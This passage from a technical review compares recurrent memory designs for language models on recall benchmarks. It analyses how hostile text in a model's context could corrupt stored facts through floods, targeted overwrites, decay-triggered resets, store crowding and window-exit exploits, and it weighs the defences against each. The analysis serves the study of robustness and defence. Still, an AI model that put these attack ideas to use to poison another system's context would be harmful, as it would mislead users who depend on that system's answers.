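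Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared models with 1.3 billion parameters and equal state sizes on needle tests with several keys. *Kalman Delta Networks* repeated part of the comparison with the same training recipe and added two designs of its own, described below. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Hatamizadeh and colleagues, 1K tokens | Hatamizadeh and colleagues, 4K | *Kalman Delta Networks*, 1K | *Kalman Delta Networks*, 4K |
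|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 58.0 | 27.8 | – | – |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 54.0 | 28.0 | 47.4 | 26.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 72.6 | 37.8 | 50.6 | 31.4 |
| Isotropic KDN | – | – | 41.6 | 23.4 |
| Diagonal KDN | – | – | 62.2 | 33.8 |

Gated DeltaNet-2 leads Kimi Delta Attention by 10 to 19 points in its developers' runs, but by only 3 to 5 in the other paper. The two papers also report conflicting results on which model predicts text better. In the earlier tests by Oh and colleagues, Gated DeltaNet-2 scored slightly below Gated DeltaNet. The separate gates may well help, but each paper's results favour its own design, and the size of the benefit is uncertain.

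Most of the gain seems to come from the erase gate. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues reduced the write gate to a single number per token, the score at 4,000 tokens fell from 37.8% to 35.2%. Doing the same to the erase gate lowered it to 30.6%. A version that kept both gates but never subtracted the old value scored 30.9%.

Separating the erase and write gates does not by itself make old pairs last longer under a flood. Under the assumptions of the earlier lifetime estimate, a constant write gate scales old values, new values and noise equally, so the lifetime depends only on the erase gate. An erase gate of 0.1 gives a lifetime of about 360 writes, the same as with β = 0.1. Separate gates help only if the model varies them, for example by erasing little while it reads filler. But the model computes both gates from the current token, so hostile text can influence them. A write under the victim's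 key with both gates near 1 still replaces the stored value. The new design also makes deletion easier, because a token can now erase a stored value even if its own value is not zero.

### Two correlated keys under least squares

The delta rule damages other pairs because it makes every change along the new key. A least-squares memory instead uses the matrix with the smallest total squared error over all pairs stored so far. Suppose an empty memory stores the value (3, 1) under the key (1, 0), then the value (2, 5) under the key (0.6, 0.8). The keys have a dot product of 0.6.

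| Update | Read-out under the first key | Error | Read-out under the second key | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta rule, one pass at β = 1 | (3.12, 3.64) | 2.64 | (2, 5) | 0 |
| Least squares | (3, 1) | 0 | (2, 5) | 0 |

Before the second write, both memories return (1.8, 0.6) for the second key, so the write error is (0.2, 4.4). The delta rule multiplies this error by the row vector (0.6, 0.8) and adds the result to the state. Least squares uses the row vector (0, 1.25) instead, which has a dot product of 1 with the second key and 0 with the first. The least-squares write therefore fully corrects the read-out for the second key without changing the read-out for the first.

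To find this direction in one pass, the memory needs a second matrix, of size d_k × d_k, that summarises the earlier keys. Behrouz and colleagues trace this method to a 2023 proposal by von Oswald and colleagues. MesaNet belongs to the same family. Behrouz and colleagues object that the exact solution is hard to compute in parallel during training and cannot drop text that no longer matters. Its recall can still be excellent, as Morrill and Zemel's copying test showed.

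Least squares should also resist flooding much better. New pairs do no damage as long as all the keys are linearly independent. Beyond d_k pairs, each value has an average weight of d_k/n in its own read-out, where n is the number of pairs. With random keys, vectors of length 128 and 1,000 candidates, the method used earlier suggests that a typical pair remains recallable until the memory holds about 1,300 pairs, compared with a lifetime of about 140 writes for the delta rule at β = 1. Writing 128 pairs with orthonormal keys erases a delta-rule memory completely, but would leave half of a single stored value under least squares. However, a memory that weights all pairs equally eventually holds too many to recall new ones reliably, so it still needs some way to forget.

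A targeted overwrite becomes a matter of counting. If the text states v under a key r times and v′ under the same key s times, and the other keys are independent of it, the memory returns the average

(rv + sv′)/(r + s).

In the example, one contradictory write of (4, 0) under the first key gives (3.5, 0.5), halfway between the stored value and the new one. The attacker has to repeat the false value more often than the victim stated the true one. A user correcting an outdated value faces the same obstacle, because the memory processes corrections and attacks in the same way.

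### Updates over a window of recent pairs

The Omega rule in *ATLAS* is a compromise between the delta rule and least squares. Behrouz and colleagues define the error at token t as

Σ γᵢ‖Skᵢ − vᵢ‖²,

summed over the latest c pairs, and take a gradient step on it. The model computes the weights γᵢ, which lie between 0 and 1 and let it ignore some of the pairs. A window of one pair gives the delta rule. A window over the whole text, together with an exact solution instead of a gradient step, gives least squares.

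A single step does not prevent the damage in the example. When the second pair arrives, the memory still returns the first value correctly, so the first pair contributes nothing to the gradient and the write is the same as under the delta rule. The next step can repair the damage if the first pair is still in the window. With both pairs weighted at 1 and a step size of 1 on half the squared error, each further step reduces the error to 60% of its previous size. After ten steps, the largest error would be about 0.016.

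ATLAS outperformed Titans on BABILong at ten million tokens, but it also uses longer polynomial keys and a different optimiser, so that result doesn't show how much the window contributed.

An attacker can exploit the point at which a pair leaves the window. While the old and new values are both in the window, their gradients oppose each other. Once the victim's pair has left, only the attacker's pair still contributes a gradient for that key. Each pair also takes part in up to c updates, so one false statement can have the effect of many. At a step size of 0.02, a window of 35 tokens could let a single statement outweigh the old value if the other keys in the window don't interfere. The weights γᵢ could prevent this only if the model learned to make them small for that statement.

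### Writes weighted by confidence

*Kalman Delta Networks* (KDN) adapts the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The memory keeps a matrix P that describes how uncertain it is about each direction of key space, and replaces the fixed step along k with

S + (v − Sk)gᵀ, where g = Pk/(r + kᵀPk).

The number r measures how noisy the new value is. Each write lowers the uncertainty along its key. Between writes, the model adds some uncertainty back to allow for changes in the text. In the two-key example, if both observations are noise-free, g for the second write is (0, 1.25), the same vector that least squares uses.

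Suppose the uncertainty along one key starts at 1, r is 1, and only writes to that key change the uncertainty. The first write has a strength of 1/2, the second 1/3 and the third 1/4. After the victim has written the same pair nine times, an attacker's first write has a strength of only 1/11, and it takes ten false writes to outweigh the nine true ones. A legitimate correction would also take ten writes. Under an ordinary delta rule at β = ½, one write would narrowly suffice in either case.

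The protection weakens as the uncertainty grows back. If every token adds 0.01 to the uncertainty, then after 100 tokens under unrelated keys the next write to the victim's key has a strength of 0.52, and one false statement is enough. Some regrowth is necessary, or the memory could never accept a change. But the model computes both r and the added uncertainty from the text, so hostile text that the model scores as reliable, or that suggests a change of topic, could restore a high write strength sooner.

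The full matrix P requires too many computing resources for large-scale training, so the paper tests two approximations. Isotropic KDN keeps one uncertainty value per head, and Diagonal KDN keeps one per entry of the key. In the table above, Diagonal KDN beats Kimi Delta Attention by 7 to 15 points, while Isotropic KDN scores below it. Tracking uncertainty separately for each entry of the key therefore seems to matter for recall among competing keys.

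The diagonal version at first gave stored pairs almost no protection. With the starting values above and a key of 128 equally large entries, one write should reduce the uncertainty along that key from 1 to 0.5, but the approximation leaves it at 0.99. The paper corrects this by multiplying the information gained from each write by a factor μ, usually set to d_k. In a trained 750-million-parameter model, this lowered the average fraction of the error that each write corrects from 0.94 to 0.83.

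An average of 0.83 is still close to a full overwrite. But it covers all tokens, many of which presumably have unfamiliar keys that should cause strong writes, so the average for repeated keys may be lower. Changing only μ from 1 to 4d_k in trained models lowered the average from 0.89 to 0.86, so most of the larger drop seems to come from what the models learned during training.

These approximations can also lower the uncertainty about keys that the text has never used. The diagonal version does not distinguish between two orthogonal keys whose entries differ only in sign. In the example, writing one of them would reduce the strength of the first write to the other from 1/2 to 1/3. In the isotropic version, writing any key has this effect on every other key in the same head. A flood might therefore make the memory store later facts more slowly, while protecting older ones from replacement.

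### Larger states with sparse addressing

Another remedy is to make the memory much larger. *Sparse Delta Memory* (Cabannes, Mazaré and colleagues, 2026) replaces the matrix of Gated DeltaNet with a large table of slots. For each token, a head scores all its slots, applies decay and the delta rule to the 64 with the highest scores, and leaves the rest unchanged. To reduce the compute needed for scoring, the head splits a projected vector into two halves and scores each slot as the sum of one entry from each half.

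Their largest model has 8 billion parameters and a state of about 8 billion numbers, while Gated DeltaNet's state has 2.2 million. Computation per token is nearly the same, but training steps take 16% longer, and the state occupies about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per number.

They also trained both models, and one with full attention, for another 400 steps on a mix of tasks. In the main task, about 58% of the mix, the model had to find one value in an 8,000-token text containing only similarly worded key-value statements, with roughly 350 pairs in all. The rest of the mix was other retrieval tasks and computer code. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the main task before and after this training.

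| Model | 4K tokens, before | 4K, after | 16K, before | 16K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 4.6 | 92.8 | 0.4 | 8.0 |
| Sparse Delta Memory | 18.4 | 98.8 | 1.8 | 66.8 |
| Full attention | 97.6 | 100.0 | 68.2 | 96.6 |

Before the extra training, the larger state hardly helped. Gated DeltaNet's improvement at 4,000 tokens shows that its low score there wasn't due to a lack of capacity. The larger state made the biggest difference at 16,000 tokens, twice the length of the training texts.

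The type of key also affected recall. With 200 pairs and the values held fixed, the sparse memory recalled 30% when the keys were distinct letters, 19% with words, 7% with numbers and 3% with UUIDs, which are long random identifiers. Cabannes and colleagues attribute the decline to similar keys selecting the same slots. Gated DeltaNet recalled 2%, 8%, 6% and 3% with the same key types, so its results did not follow this order. Full attention scored at least 90% with every key type.

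A flood must reach the victim's slots to do damage. With 230,400 slots per head, an attacker would need at least 3,600 writes to touch all of them, compared with 64 orthonormal writes to cover Gated DeltaNet's keys in this experiment. The decay attack is also weaker, because one token can fade only 64 slots. But writes from real text are not spread evenly over the table. Two tokens typically share about 25 of their 64 slots (about 24% of all the slots either token uses). Some heads write an 8,000-token text into only about 1,200 slots, which a flood could cover much sooner.

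Extra slots do not prevent an overwrite under an identical key, because the same key selects the same slots however large the table is. The weights of the selected slots add up to 1, so their squares add up to less than 1 and a single write corrects only part of the error. A fact that the victim has repeated may therefore take several hostile writes to displace. But in a test that changed an entity's value several times, the model returned the latest value in 47 of 48 trials, and its successive writes went to the same slots 130 to 350 times as often as expected by chance. Reusing slots is desirable when a text updates a fact, which is why Cabannes and colleagues warn against suppressing all collisions, but an attacker could also exploit it.

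The table also starts from values that the model learned during pretraining, which improve its answers to general-knowledge questions. Hostile writes could therefore damage knowledge that never appeared in the text, although a fresh copy of the table would restore it for the next context.

### A small exact store for surprising tokens

HOLA, the design in *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention*, keeps a Gated DeltaNet state and adds a store of 64 exact key-value pairs to each layer. It ranks tokens by β‖v − Sk‖, the size of their write to the state, and stores the pairs from the 64 highest-ranked tokens. Each layer reads its store with softmax attention, so a query that closely matches a stored key can retrieve that key's value almost unchanged.

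At 340 million parameters, HOLA found 58% of single needles in texts of 32,000 tokens. The same model without a store found 14%, and one that stored the 64 most recent pairs found 24%. When a text of 4,000 tokens contained several keys, HOLA scored 30%, the model without a store 17%, and the one that stored recent pairs 13%. The choice of which pairs to keep evidently matters more than having a store at all. Each test had only 100 questions, but HOLA's lead at 32,000 tokens is far too large to be chance.

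An attacker can use the same rule to fill the store. A text with 64 tokens that cause larger writes than the victim's pair would push that pair out of a layer's store. Random strings might do this if the model also gives them a high β. Scores don't fall with age, so the attacker's entries stay until pairs with higher scores replace them. An attacker whose text comes first could therefore keep the victim's later facts out. An operator could reserve some places for the user's instructions, since the software that assembles the prompt can usually mark where untrusted text begins.

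An attacker who contradicts a stored fact causes a large write error, so the false pair is likely to enter the store as well as the matrix. If the true pair is still in the store under the same key, softmax gives the two equal weight and the store returns the average of their values. The matrix has moved towards the false value, so the combined output would favour the false value, but it would still contain some of the true value, which a later layer might use.

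### An exact store that can grow

*Hybrid Associative Memories* (Lufkin, Figliolia and colleagues, 2026) describes an exact store that grows with the text. In the basic version, a token enters the store if the matrix predicts its value poorly in every head. In another version, a small trained network selects the tokens to store. All the models below have about 800 million parameters, and the scores are for needle tests with several keys.

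| Model | Share of tokens in the exact store | 4K tokens | 16K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet alone | 0% | 37 | 17 |
| Selection by prediction error | 25% | 34 | 13 |
| Selection by prediction error | 50% | 42 | 31 |
| Selection by prediction error | 75% | 72 | 61 |
| Selection by a trained network | 50% | 95 | 69 |
| Gated DeltaNet alternating with full attention | 50% on average | 83 | 77 |

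Prediction error was a poor guide to which tokens to store. Storing the most surprising quarter of the tokens was no better than storing none, while a trained network did far better with half of them. Lufkin and colleagues caution that scores vary considerably between models of this size. Part of the problem may be that the matrix loses its contents. In example texts, they found that the decay factor α often fell below 0.05, which almost clears a head's state. The tokens that follow then look surprising because the matrix no longer holds what came before.

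These resets suggest that ordinary text can trigger nearly complete erasure in Gated DeltaNet, so an attacker may be able to find phrases for the decay attack described earlier.

A store that never evicts entries protects them from such resets and from being pushed out by hostile text. An attacker can still increase the memory and compute the store needs. If every hostile token qualifies for entry, the store grows by one entry per token, as in a transformer. If the operator then caps the store's size or raises the threshold for entry, surprising text may again crowd out the victim's facts.

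Under a targeted overwrite, the victim's pair would remain in the store next to the attacker's if the model had stored it. The attention used here encodes positions, so the model can distinguish the later statement from the earlier one. It may still use the later one, because that is the right choice whenever a later statement corrects an earlier one.
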